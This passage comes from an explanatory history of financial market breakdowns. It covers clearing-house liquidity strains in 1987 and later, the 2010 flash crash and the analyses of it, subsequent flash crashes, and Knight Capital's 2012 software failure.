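| Levy on surviving members | Up to a limit | 0 | 9 |

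The failed member pays first, so careful members lose nothing until its funds are gone. The clearing house's own capital comes next, which gives its managers a reason to set margins high enough. If even the levy falls short, some clearing houses can reduce what they pay the winners or cancel contracts, which means the guarantee has in effect failed.

The waterfall determines who bears the loss, but the clearing house may still not get the cash in time. Some of the margin may be in securities, which it has to sell or borrow against within hours. The banks that have promised to lend to it are often clearing members too, and they face larger margin calls on the same morning. International standards therefore require a clearing house to hold enough cash, or have reliable means of getting it, to make its payments if the member that would owe the most defaults.

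### 19 and 20 October 1987

On Monday the CME's clearing house called for $2.0 billion of variation margin, $1.6 billion of it during the day. The Options Clearing Corporation, which clears stock options, made four calls that day and collected $1.0 billion. On Tuesday morning the CME's clearing house called for another $2.1 billion and the Options Clearing Corporation for another $0.9 billion, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that the CME's calls were about ten times their normal size.

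On Monday, neither clearing house paid out the money it collected during the day. This precaution protected each clearing house but drained cash from the market as a whole. A firm that lost $50 million on options and gained $50 million on futures had to find $50 million at once and wait until Tuesday for its gains, even though it had lost nothing overall. Sellers of stock had to wait out the five-day settlement cycle for their money.

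Members borrowed the money from the four banks that settled payments for the CME, then repaid those banks with loans from New York banks. Tuesday's margin calls exceeded the settlement banks' lending limits. The bankers did not know which of their customers had lost money elsewhere, and some doubted that the clearing houses could collect everything they were owed. Some withdrew credit lines they had never formally committed, or restricted new loans.

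Late on Monday night Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, asked Leo Melamed of the CME whether the exchange would open in the morning. Melamed recalled answering, "I do not know." The exchange opened after borrowing $100 million from the bank Continental Illinois to cover its obligations, according to Money and Banking's *Black Monday* (2017), a commentary by economists. Continental also put several hundred million dollars into its affiliate First Options, the largest firm clearing options trades, against the express wishes of its federal supervisor. The federal government had owned 60% of Continental's shares since rescuing it in 1984.

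Payments then ran late. The CME normally finished paying by noon, but at that hour two members were still owed $1.5 billion, which they received only after 3 p.m. Powell identified them as Goldman Sachs and Kidder, Peabody. Both had already credited their customers with winnings. A computer fault had interrupted transfers between New York and Chicago for two and a half hours, and settlement at the Options Clearing Corporation also ran two and a half hours late. Rumors spread that the CME's clearing house was insolvent, and some investors refused to buy futures. Firms that had not received their money became less willing to lend, so the next payment took even longer.

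The CME's committee of inquiry said that "all margin calls were met, no clearing member defaulted," a statement that FEE, a free-market foundation, quoted in the exchange's defense. The statement was accurate, and the task force agreed that the cause was the complexity of the clearing system, not a real shortage of capital. But the clearing members met their calls with loans that the banks had been reluctant to make.

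### How the Federal Reserve got the banks to lend

Before the markets opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced its "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity." It bought government securities earlier in the day than usual, and banks' overnight borrowing rate fell from over 7.5% to about 7%. Officials also called the heads of the big New York banks. Gerald Corrigan, president of the New York Fed, called John Reed of Citicorp, and Citicorp's lending to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with the usual $200 million to $400 million.

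Bernhardt and Eckblad reported in *Stock Market Crash of 1987* that the ten largest New York banks nearly doubled such lending that week, although banks did not borrow more from the Federal Reserve's own lending window. Bernanke reasoned in 1990 that "making these loans must have been a money-losing strategy" for each bank on its own, because otherwise the banks would not have needed persuading. If all the banks lent, the system would survive and the loans would probably be good, but a bank that lent while the others held back might lose everything. On this view the Federal Reserve solved a coordination problem, and Bernanke concluded that it had been vital to protecting the clearing system.

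Within three months, the task force warned that the rescue might lead traders to take more risk because they would expect the Federal Reserve to bail them out.

### What people knew before the crash

Bankers had seen parts of this before. In the panic of 1873, banks stopped lending to stockbrokers for the day and the New York Stock Exchange had to close (McSherry and Wilson, 2013). In the panic of 1907, the clearing houses through which banks exchanged checks ran short of cash and issued emergency loan certificates to their members. Bernanke (2011), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, traced its founding partly to that panic in his speech *Clearinghouses, Financial Stability, and Financial Reform*. After the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, several banks tried to take back payments they had already sent, and payments jammed widely, according to Marshall in *Liquidity, Settlement Risks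 and Systemic Stability*.

Officials had also begun to worry about loans that last only a few hours. In 1985 the Federal Reserve adopted a policy to limit the overdrafts that banks ran with it during the day. Carlson found that some of the CME's settlement banks were uneasy about how much they lent to securities firms in this way. Officials and bankers had identified the weakness, but not how a crash would strain this credit with record margin calls in one morning. Nobody is known to have made that connection in a dated statement before October 1987, so the gridlock counts as a miss.

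Insiders missed this problem even though they could have worked it out from the rules. Margin calls grow with price movements, the clearing houses collected before they paid, and banks did not have to lend to cover the gap. Exchange officials knew the margin rules and bankers knew the credit lines, but few people had reason to study both.

### What the official studies changed

The task force wanted a single clearing system for stocks, futures and options, so that gains in one market could offset losses in another. Congress and the exchanges never created one and made narrower repairs instead. In March 1988 the CFTC reported work on making a settlement bank's confirmation of a margin payment final, so that the clearing house could safely pay out after receiving it. Later that year the CME and the Options Clearing Corporation planned to exchange position data overnight and set one margin requirement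 on a combined portfolio (CFTC, 1988).

*Clearance and Settlement Reform*, an April 1990 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the exchanges could process more trades and that both clearing houses had arranged to make payments during the day as well as collect them. Most of the reforms that needed cooperation between markets were unfinished, and it was unclear whether members could borrow enough in another crash. GAO warned in the subtitle that the markets were "still at risk." No American clearing house failed in the crises that followed, so the warning was a false alarm as a forecast of collapse. But Bernanke said in 2011 that the measures taken after 1987 had helped clearing houses withstand 2008, which suggests that warnings of this kind did some good.

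The Group of Thirty, a private body of bankers and officials, published nine recommendations of its own in March 1989, with target dates in 1990 and 1992. The best known was that stock trades should settle within three business days by 1992. Ruder (1989), in *Remarks on the Group of Thirty Report on International Clearance and Settlement*, praised the report as an extremely important contribution. The United States did not reach the three-day cycle until 1995.

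The Group of Thirty's recommendations concerned corporate securities, as FINRA's *Notice To Members 89-59* told American brokers. The worst trouble of 1987 had been in futures and options, which already settled the next day. A shorter settlement cycle also leaves less time to find the cash. The Group was right about the risk it addressed, but its recommendations offered little protection against a repeat of 20 October 1987.

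*Trading Around the Clock* (1990), the Office of Technology Assessment's background paper for Congress on markets starting to trade across time zones, came closer. It listed default and the payment process as separate policy problems and treated the differences between countries' clearing systems as a risk. Britain's stock market, for example, then had neither a central depository nor a separate clearing house. The paper also asked whether the world needed an international regulator.

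After Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, five large clearing houses asked for $27 billion of extra margin over two days, about five times the average. Members paid, though Powell said the sums surprised many. The calls came from clearing houses in many countries, often to the same few banks. The 1990 paper was a partial warning, since it described the cross-border risk but did not predict that a handful of global banks would link the clearing houses.

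### GameStop in 2021 and nickel in 2022

In January 2021 small investors, many using the brokerage app Robinhood, rushed to buy shares in the video-game retailer GameStop. Stock trades took two business days to settle at the time, so NSCC, the stock clearing house, was guaranteeing two days of purchases in a stock whose price was swinging sharply.

According to testimony that Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, gave a House committee the following month, NSCC sent the firm an automated notice shortly after 5 a.m. on 28 January requiring it to deposit about $3 billion more. Over $2.2 billion of the requirement was a surcharge for having too little capital relative to its risk. Federal rules barred Robinhood from using its customers' cash for the deposit. Robinhood stopped customers from buying GameStop and several other stocks but let them sell, because sales could only reduce the unsettled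 purchases that NSCC was guarding against. NSCC then waived the surcharge, and Robinhood deposited about $700 million. GameStop's share price fell 44% that day.

NSCC's demand is enough to explain Robinhood's decision, though many customers suspected that the company was protecting hedge funds that had bet against the stock. NSCC lost nothing, and investors who had never heard of it bore the cost. The waiver is harder to judge, because enforcing such a charge to the letter may bankrupt a member that has harmed nobody, but waiving it under pressure leaves the clearing house with less protection than its rules suggest.

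Powell had warned of the squeeze in 2017. He said that margin demands rise steeply in volatile markets, that members have little time to pay, and that trouble can arise even when every firm is solvent. He was thinking mainly of derivatives and large banks, and did not predict that a broker would respond by stopping its customers from trading on one side of a market. The SEC later moved to one-day settlement partly in response to the episode.

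On 8 March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled in a few hours and passed $100,000 a tonne. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled that day's trades, worth about $12 billion. It later told the High Court in London that its clearing house would otherwise have had to call for almost $20 billion of margin, and that several members would probably have defaulted. The court upheld the decision. The clearing house survived, but traders who had sold at the high prices lost their profits.

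### Safer, or one bigger failure?

The case for central clearing rests mainly on its record. American clearing houses survived the crises of 1907, 1987 and 2008. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the London clearing house LCH closed out $9 trillion of its interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another, without using up the margin Lehman had posted. The insurer AIG, by contrast, had built up huge losses on derivatives that no clearing house had cleared. In 2009 the G20 governments agreed to move standardized derivatives into clearing houses, and Congress required this in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

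The record is worse outside the United States. In October 1987 Hong Kong's futures clearing house could not meet its obligations, and the stock and futures exchanges closed for four days while the government and banks arranged a HK$2 billion rescue. Bernanke attributed the American record to good planning and "some degree of good luck." In his 2011 speech he borrowed a Mark Twain character's warning that if you put all your eggs in one basket, you had better watch that basket.

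*Clearinghouses as Liquidity Partitioning* (Squire, 2014) responds to two objections to the mandate. Critics argue that a clearing house moves risk around instead of reducing it, and that if one failed the government would have to bail it out. Squire, a law professor, argues that a clearing house settles a bankrupt member's netted debts quickly, while ordinary creditors may wait years for a bankruptcy court. Quick payment reduces harm by keeping the other members from running short of cash.

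The case for clearing houses is strong when one member fails and weaker when the clearing house itself does. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote in a 2014 paper that clearing houses reduce the connections between firms, "but not if they fail," and that one is unlikely to fail unless at least one of its largest members already has. Money and Banking added in 2017 that American law had no plan for an insolvent clearing house. The Federal Reserve may lend to one that is solvent but short of cash, but Money and Banking's economists found it hard to imagine a crisis that would leave a clearing house short of cash but still solvent.

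No major clearing house has failed since the mandate took effect, so these forecasts are still unresolved. They describe a plausible mechanism but give no date or size. An earlier warning was even vaguer. *G30 proposes major clearance reforms and emphasises risk issues* reported that Andrew Large of the Bank of England said in 2003 that "the wrong combination of market shocks and financial dislocations" might overtax the clearing infrastructure. It is hard to say what event would have proved him wrong.

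The mandate grew in December 2023, when the SEC adopted a rule that will send much of the trading in US government debt through clearing houses. Although this debt seems the safest thing to clear, since its price tends to rise in a crisis, Powell had pointed out in 2017 that clearing it takes unusually large amounts of cash. The buyer pays the full price of the bonds, while the two sides of most derivatives exchange only the change in value.

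## Electronic trading and flash crashes

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 1,000 points and regained much of the loss within about twenty minutes. The problem was in the execution of trades. Computers matched most orders by then, and for a few minutes that afternoon there were almost no buyers. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had been trading at around $40 and sold for a cent. Clearing, which comes after execution, worked normally, and every stock-index futures trade at the CME cleared and settled.

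### How computers match orders

An electronic market keeps an order book, a list of standing orders to buy and sell at stated prices. The most important one on 6 May was for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that the CME introduced in 1997 and that trades only by computer. One contract is worth $50 times the index, about $55,000 that day, and its price moves in steps of a quarter of a point, or $12.50. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the CME's computer fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Anyone can see how many contracts are waiting at the ten nearest price steps on each side, but not who placed the orders.

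Suppose buyers are waiting for 100 contracts at 1,100.00, 200 at 1,099.75 and 300 at 1,099.50. A fund that sells 400 contracts at once uses up the bids at the first two prices and sells the last 100 at 1,099.50, so the best bid falls by half a point. If the buyers had cancelled half their orders a moment earlier, only 300 contracts' worth of bids would have remained, and the fund would have had to accept an even lower price for the last 100. Traders call the quantity waiting in the order book its depth, and it can change much faster than the price.

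On the old trading floor, the specialist in each stock had a duty to buy when nobody else would bid near the market price. Most firms that took over this business in electronic markets have no such duty. They practice high-frequency trading, submitting and cancelling orders within fractions of a second and holding positions briefly. A firm might bid 1,100.00 for a contract and offer one at 1,100.25, earning $12.50 each time it buys one and sells one at those prices. It loses money if the price drops while it holds contracts, so its software keeps positions small and cancels bids when the market looks dangerous.

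Stock trading had also spread across many venues. The New York Stock Exchange handled 79% of trading in its listed stocks in January 2005 but only 25% in October 2009, according to the SEC's January 2010 concept release, a request for public comment on how the stock market worked. The rest took place on other exchanges and electronic networks, in about 32 private systems known as dark pools, and at more than 200 brokers that filled customers' orders themselves. Nobody sets a common price for all these venues. Prices stay in line because traders' computers buy a stock where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive.

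### 6 May 2010, from 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Markets began the day badly because of the Greek debt crisis, which had led to deadly violence in Athens the day before. By 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which news reports identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge stocks it owned. The table gives the main events in New York time.

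| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling futures |
| 2:41 | Futures begin to fall about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:28 | Futures reach their low of 1,056, and the CME pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:47 | 3M reaches its low of $67.98 |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble, above $60 earlier in the day, reaches its low of $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture trades at $0.01 |
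| 3:08 | Futures are nearly back to their price before the fall |

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* pointed out that the fund company could have sold the whole block to one dealer at an agreed price, handed the order to a broker or managed the sale itself. Instead it set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went. The sale took about twenty minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, for which the company combined manual orders with software that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

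The rule treated volume as a measure of how much selling the market could absorb. According to the CME's figures, traders exchanged 73,880 contracts between 2:30 and 2:35 and 247,653 between 2:40 and 2:45, so 9% of volume rose from about 6,600 contracts to about 22,300. But much of the extra volume came from fast firms passing the same contracts back and forth, so it overstated how much selling the market could absorb. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, who investigated together, compared this to a game of hot potato.

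By the time the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The selling spread to stocks through index arbitrage, as in 1987, though some traders now sold a fund that tracks the index instead of the individual stocks.

The CME's pause came from an automatic safeguard that stops trading when pending sales would push the price more than six points in one jump. For five seconds, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the computer filled none. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. Buyers came back and the price rose.

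Individual stocks kept falling. Many firms' trading software had shut down automatically because prices were moving too far, and staff wanted to check the data before restarting it. Brokers that normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead. Many of these were stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. In some stocks the only bids left were stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Market makers posted them to satisfy a rule that they must always quote both a buying and a selling price, and never expected anyone to accept them.

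Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The 60% cutoff for cancelling trades was arbitrary. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who sold for $17 did not.

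The market-wide circuit breakers adopted after 1987 did not halt trading during the 2010 flash crash. By then they required a 10% fall in the Dow, and even a fall of that size would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m.

### Rival explanations

In their final report of 30 September 2010, the two agencies' staffs traced the crash to the large sale, which came when the market was already volatile and liquidity was low. The FIA Principal Traders Group (2010), which represents firms that trade with their own money, welcomed the report and praised its thoroughness. The group had reason to be pleased, since the report traced the start of the trouble to a mutual fund company.

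CME Group, the CME's parent, disagreed. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. It called the orders legitimate hedging, and said in a separate statement that its safeguards had worked as designed (CME Group, 2010).

The percentages are correct, but they compare the sale with the wrong total, as Leland and Rubinstein did in defending portfolio insurance. High-frequency traders and other short-term dealers buy in order to sell again almost at once, so their trading inflates the volume without taking contracts off the market for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that over four days, including 6 May, these dealers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, while the fund company was trying to sell more than twelve times as many. According to theory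 cited in the same paper, the dealers' capacity is so small because being ready to trade at every moment is expensive. Firms therefore hold too little in reserve for a rare surge of selling, and the price must drop a long way to attract buyers for the rest.

CME Group had a better argument about stocks. Its *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the crash, pointed out that futures were already rising while some stocks were still collapsing. CME Group suspected that conflicting rules among stock exchanges were the cause. When a stock's price moved too fast, the New York exchange slowed trading in it, and orders then went to other venues with fewer buyers and no such rule. The published times fit this explanation for two of the paper's three examples. Procter & Gamble reached its low 83 seconds after the New York exchange slowed trading in it, and Accenture 104 seconds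 after. But 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in it, so the conflicting rules cannot explain that fall.

#### What fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had the CME's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts behind it. They sorted accounts by their behavior on the first three days, then looked at what the same accounts did in the crash on 6 May. Traditional market makers usually bought as the price fell and sold as it rose, but this pattern changed that day. High-frequency traders usually bought in the seconds when the price rose and sold when it fell, and they kept doing so in the crash.

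The official report drew partly on an early version of this study, so the two are not independent. In an intermediate draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The abstract of the published paper says only that these traders' trading pattern did not change. That is a weak defense of fast trading, because the usual pattern did little to slow a fall, and investors had come to depend on firms that behaved this way.

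#### Broken links between venues

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, studied the arbitrage that normally links venues. If it stops, a seller in one venue can reach only the buyers there, so the price falls further than it would in a connected market. They argue that this happened to the fund company, which paid heavily for selling only in futures. They also reported in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that prices of the same stock had drifted apart across venues just before the crash, and that the stocks whose links broke first were the first to crash.

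Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive, and it leaves open why the arbitrage links between markets broke. Arbitrageurs may have stopped trading because prices had already become too wild to trust, in which case the broken links spread the crash rather than starting it. There is also a dispute about how forcefully the selling program sold. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that it only placed orders that waited for a buyer, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders waited and half took the best price available.

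#### The Sarao case

In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating E-mini prices. He used spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. For more than two hours on 6 May 2010, his software kept up to $200 million of sell orders just above the market price and changed them some 19,000 times so that nobody could accept them. At times they made up more than a fifth of the sell orders in the book. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020.

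His guilt does not prove that he caused the crash. He switched the software off at about 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began, and he had used it on many other days without a crash. His orders may have made buyers more cautious beforehand, but they probably did little more.

The case showed that analysts had been too confident in October 2010, when several told WatersTechnology that there had been no manipulation. In its statement on the charges, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This claim was also weak, because the regulators' staffs had found that the sale that triggered the crash took place in that market.

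The official account remains the best explanation of why futures fell. It explains less well why a few hundred stocks and funds fared so much worse than the index. For those, the scattered trading venues, the software that shut down and the stub quotes matter more than the sale of 75,000 contracts.

### What insiders had expected

The economist Fischer Black, later famous for a formula for pricing options, proposed a fully automated stock exchange in 1971. He wanted to replace the specialist with a network of computers and predicted that this would make trading much cheaper without causing "any additional instability in stock prices." He also thought the system would be fair to small investors.

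Black was right about costs. Until 1997 most American stocks moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, so an investor who bought 200 shares and immediately sold them usually lost at least $25. After 2001, when prices moved in cents, the loss could be as little as $2. Automation contributed to that saving along with the smaller step. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the New York exchange's switch to automatic price quotes in 2003 and found that computer trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, mainly in large stocks. They cautioned that prices were generally rising in their sample and that the benefit might not hold in a turbulent market.

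Black's forecast about stability was wrong. He had in mind one central network rather than dozens of competing venues, but the E-mini traded in a single electronic book, and that book also ran out of buyers. Black had, however, described the choice the fund company faced. He wrote that in a liquid market an investor can sell a large holding slowly at close to the current price, or at once at a discount that grows with the size of the sale. He did not foresee that other people's stop-loss orders would also be filled at the discounted price.

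The Office of Technology Assessment was more careful in 1990, when some foreign exchanges were building fully electronic markets. It wrote that "no one is sure" of the costs, benefits and risks of these markets, and advised Congress that there was too little experience to justify requiring any particular technology. It neither warned of harm nor ruled it out, which was right given the evidence at the time.

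Elsewhere in the report the Office did warn that computer-assisted strategies could cause short-term price swings or spread selling from one market to another, and that the swings might lead to further crashes. By its count, the market had fallen more than 4% in a day only twice between 1955 and 1982, and ten times between 1982 and the middle of 1990. The warning was partial. The Office foresaw that selling in futures would reach stocks, which had already happened in 1987, but it expected the danger to come from large investors' strategies and did not mention that market makers could leave. According to WatersTechnology's *OTA's Draft Report On Market Technology Condemned By Irate Exchange Officials*, an advisory panel of academics, exchange officials and executives attacked the draft for factual errors, unsupported arguments and harsh language, and the Office agreed to revise it.

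Richard Bookstaber, who had worked on portfolio insurance at Morgan Stanley in 1987 and later managed risk for Wall Street firms and hedge funds, came closest to foreseeing the mechanism. In *A Demon of Our Own Design* (2007) he argued that financial markets had become complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too fast for people to intervene. He explained the 1987 crash as a problem of speed: sellers wanted to trade immediately, but potential buyers needed hours or days to decide, so the price fell far enough to frighten them off. His explanation also fits the flash crash of 6 May 2010, with seconds in place of hours. He gave a full but very general warning, with no date or size. He was thinking mainly of hedge funds and borrowed money, and his remedy of simpler products and less borrowing would have done little about stub quotes.

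#### Fairness and stability

Most of the public argument in 2009 was about fairness. In July, Senator Charles Schumer of New York asked the SEC to ban flash orders, which an exchange showed to selected firms for a fraction of a second before the rest of the market could see them. He objected that this let some investors act on information before others. Flash orders are unrelated to flash crashes, and none of the main explanations of the 6 May 2010 crash involves them.

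That complaint can be justified even if prices never crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at a given price, just before the price rose. Slower investors therefore paid slightly more, a loss that recurs every day, whereas a crash is rare and does its damage in minutes. A rule that gave everyone the same information at the same moment would address Schumer's complaint, but it would not add buyers to the order book during a crash.

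James Brigagliano, an SEC official, combined the two concerns when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 28 October 2009. He said that faster access could help high-frequency traders with "'momentum' strategies designed to prompt sharp price movements", according to WatersTechnology's *High-Frequency Trading Special Report*. This was only a partial warning, because sharp price movements did follow within seven months, but Brigagliano expected somebody to cause them on purpose. Sarao's conduct somewhat resembles what Brigagliano feared, though Sarao was trying to make money from small moves and does not seem to have planned a crash.

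Senator Ted Kaufman of Delaware wrote to the SEC in August 2009 asking for a complete review of the stock market's structure. In later speeches he argued that large sums, rapid change and weak oversight had preceded the 2008 derivatives disaster and were now present in stock trading. He warned of a danger to the whole system earlier and more insistently than most officials, but did not say what would set it off.

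In its concept release of January 2010, the SEC asked better questions than the senators did. It noted that high-frequency firms had largely replaced dealers with formal duties, and asked whether these firms would keep trading in times of stress. It also raised the possibility that many firms with similar strategies would lose money at once and cause large price swings. On 6 May firms did withdraw, but mostly as a precaution and not because of losses. The SEC's questions fell short of a full warning. The public comment period ended on 21 April, and the SEC had not changed any rule in response by the time of the crash fifteen days later.

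### Price limits and the crashes that followed

Regulators acted quickly after stocks traded at a cent. On 20 May 2010 the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, told senators that the SEC was working with the exchanges on a way to pause trading in a single stock if its price moved too far. In a trial that began the next month, every exchange stopped trading an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. From December 2010 market makers could no longer post stub quotes and had to keep their prices within a set distance of the best ones available.

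The trial paused trading in a stock only after its price had moved too far. In 2013, a stricter system called limit up-limit down replaced the trial. The exchanges calculate a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and refuse trades outside a band around it, which for most large stocks is 5% on either side. If Accenture's average had been $40, nobody could have sold it below $38, and if the best price had stayed at that limit for 15 seconds, trading would have paused for five minutes.

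The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulatory Responses to the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published in February 2011, asked regulators to consider charging firms for excessive order cancellations and encouraging market makers to keep quoting reasonable prices. Regulators acted readily on price limits, which cost the industry little, but did much less about the reason buyers had disappeared.

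#### Treasuries, 15 October 2014

The next severe case came in a market without such limits. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US Treasury notes fell by 0.16 percentage points and climbed back, an unusually large move for the world's most heavily traded government debt. Five agencies reported in July 2015 that they had found no single cause. High-frequency firms did more than half the trading during those minutes. They kept quoting, but for much smaller amounts, while banks quoted worse prices or briefly left. The order book had thinned before the price moved, as it had on 6 May.

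The forecasts of 2007 to 2010 fit this episode better than the reforms did. Regulators had treated the flash crash as a stock market problem, though it had begun in futures.

#### Stocks, 24 August 2015

Price limits had their first hard test after a weekend of bad news about China's economy, when the Dow dropped more than 1,000 points within minutes of the opening. Large companies' shares did not trade at a cent, so the limits achieved their main purpose. But the exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day, in 471 stocks and funds, and the halts caused new problems.

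An exchange-traded fund is a basket of stocks that trades like a stock. Dealers keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying one and selling the other. If trading has stopped in ten of a fund's 50 stocks, a dealer can't calculate what the fund is worth or sell those ten stocks to offset a purchase of the fund, so the dealer bids low or stays away. Some funds fell much further than the stocks they held, which led to trading halts in the funds too. This was a second-order effect of the 2010 reform. The SEC had reason to look for it, since exchange-traded funds had already been badly affected on 6 May, and those that fell to stub quotes were the ones whose trading was spread most widely across venues.

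#### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London, when few dealers were at work, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar and recovered most of the loss within minutes. A committee of central banks, reporting through the Bank for International Settlements, found no single cause and described the event as one of a series in fast electronic markets.

By its account, the CME paused trading in sterling futures, as it had done with the E-mini in 2010, but most currency trading takes place elsewhere, directly between banks and other firms. Many of those firms' computers used the futures price as a guide, and when it stopped updating, some firms withdrew. The pound kept falling in the markets that had not paused. Halting one market can bring buyers back to it, as the CME found on 6 May 2010, but it can also leave a connected market without a reliable price.

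#### Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025

The analysts who spoke to WatersTechnology in October 2010 also said that regulators could not prevent further flash crashes. They have been right so far, although the limits have made a repeat of 2010's worst prices very unlikely for large American stocks.

A sell-off on cryptocurrency exchanges, which have few common rules, showed what happens without such limits. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and prices fell across these markets. Exchanges automatically sold the holdings of traders who had borrowed to invest and no longer had enough collateral. These sales totaled more than $19 billion in a day, a record, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Bitcoin's fall was not strictly a flash crash, because it had a cause in the news and did not fully reverse. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, did have a flash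 crash on Binance, the largest exchange, where it dropped to about 65 cents while staying close to a dollar elsewhere.

Binance had valued customers' collateral at the prices in its own order book. Traders who had pledged USDe lost their positions because of a price that existed almost nowhere else, and Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. Menkveld and Yueshen had described the same weakness in the 2010 stock market, where the links between venues failed and sellers could reach only the buyers on their own venue.

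## Software errors and outages at shared systems

Most of the programs that traded in the flash crashes worked as designed. But a faulty trading program can send mistaken orders faster than anyone can stop it, and a fault in a computer that many firms share can leave all of them unable to trade or make payments.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling its case against the firm, traces Knight's software failure to a program that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

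Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. A function called Power Peg had once done this job, using a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

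In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a program the New York Stock Exchange was launching for small investors' orders. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician mistakenly installed the code on only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the program kept buying after it had bought 500, because it received no signal to stop. From 212 customer orders it produced four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half the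 trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From 8:01 a.m. its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, managers saw a huge position growing in an account for trades that the computers could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This was a sensible first guess, but it started Power Peg on those servers too.

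### What the Chicago Fed foresaw

In the years before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange without the broker's checks on price and size, because each check took time. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (March 2010) reported that some industry experts feared a trading program "going berserk" and causing huge losses.

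It gave several examples. In 2003 an employee who had nothing to do with trading programs switched one on, and the firm was insolvent 16 seconds later. The firm took 47 minutes to notice. In 2007 a trader at Credit Suisse changed a program's settings, and the program sent the New York exchange 600,000 messages in 20 minutes. The futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million to a rogue trader in 2008 after removing limits to speed up trading. Robert Colby, a former SEC official, had said in September 2009 that if a broker learned of a customer's trades two minutes late, there could already be hundreds of thousands of them, worth billions of dollars.

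The Chicago Fed's article gave a full warning of what happened to Knight: it named the risk, traced it to weak internal controls and high speed, and gave a rough idea of the scale. Colby's figure was close on the number of trades, since Knight made about 180,000 every two minutes, but too high on their value. However, the article focused mostly on customers who bypassed their brokers' checks, whereas Knight was itself the broker and the fault was in its own router.

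One of the Chicago Fed's *Comment Letters*, from 2010, warned that a single erroneous trade could set off a cascade of others. That did not happen on 1 August 2012, when Knight distorted prices in dozens of stocks without bringing down the whole market.

### Why the market access rule did not stop it

The SEC proposed to ban unchecked access in January 2010 and adopted the market access rule that November. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed the firm's preset capital limit. It covers a broker's own trading as well as its customers'. It took effect in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure, although the SEC gave brokers until the end of November 2011 to meet some requirements.

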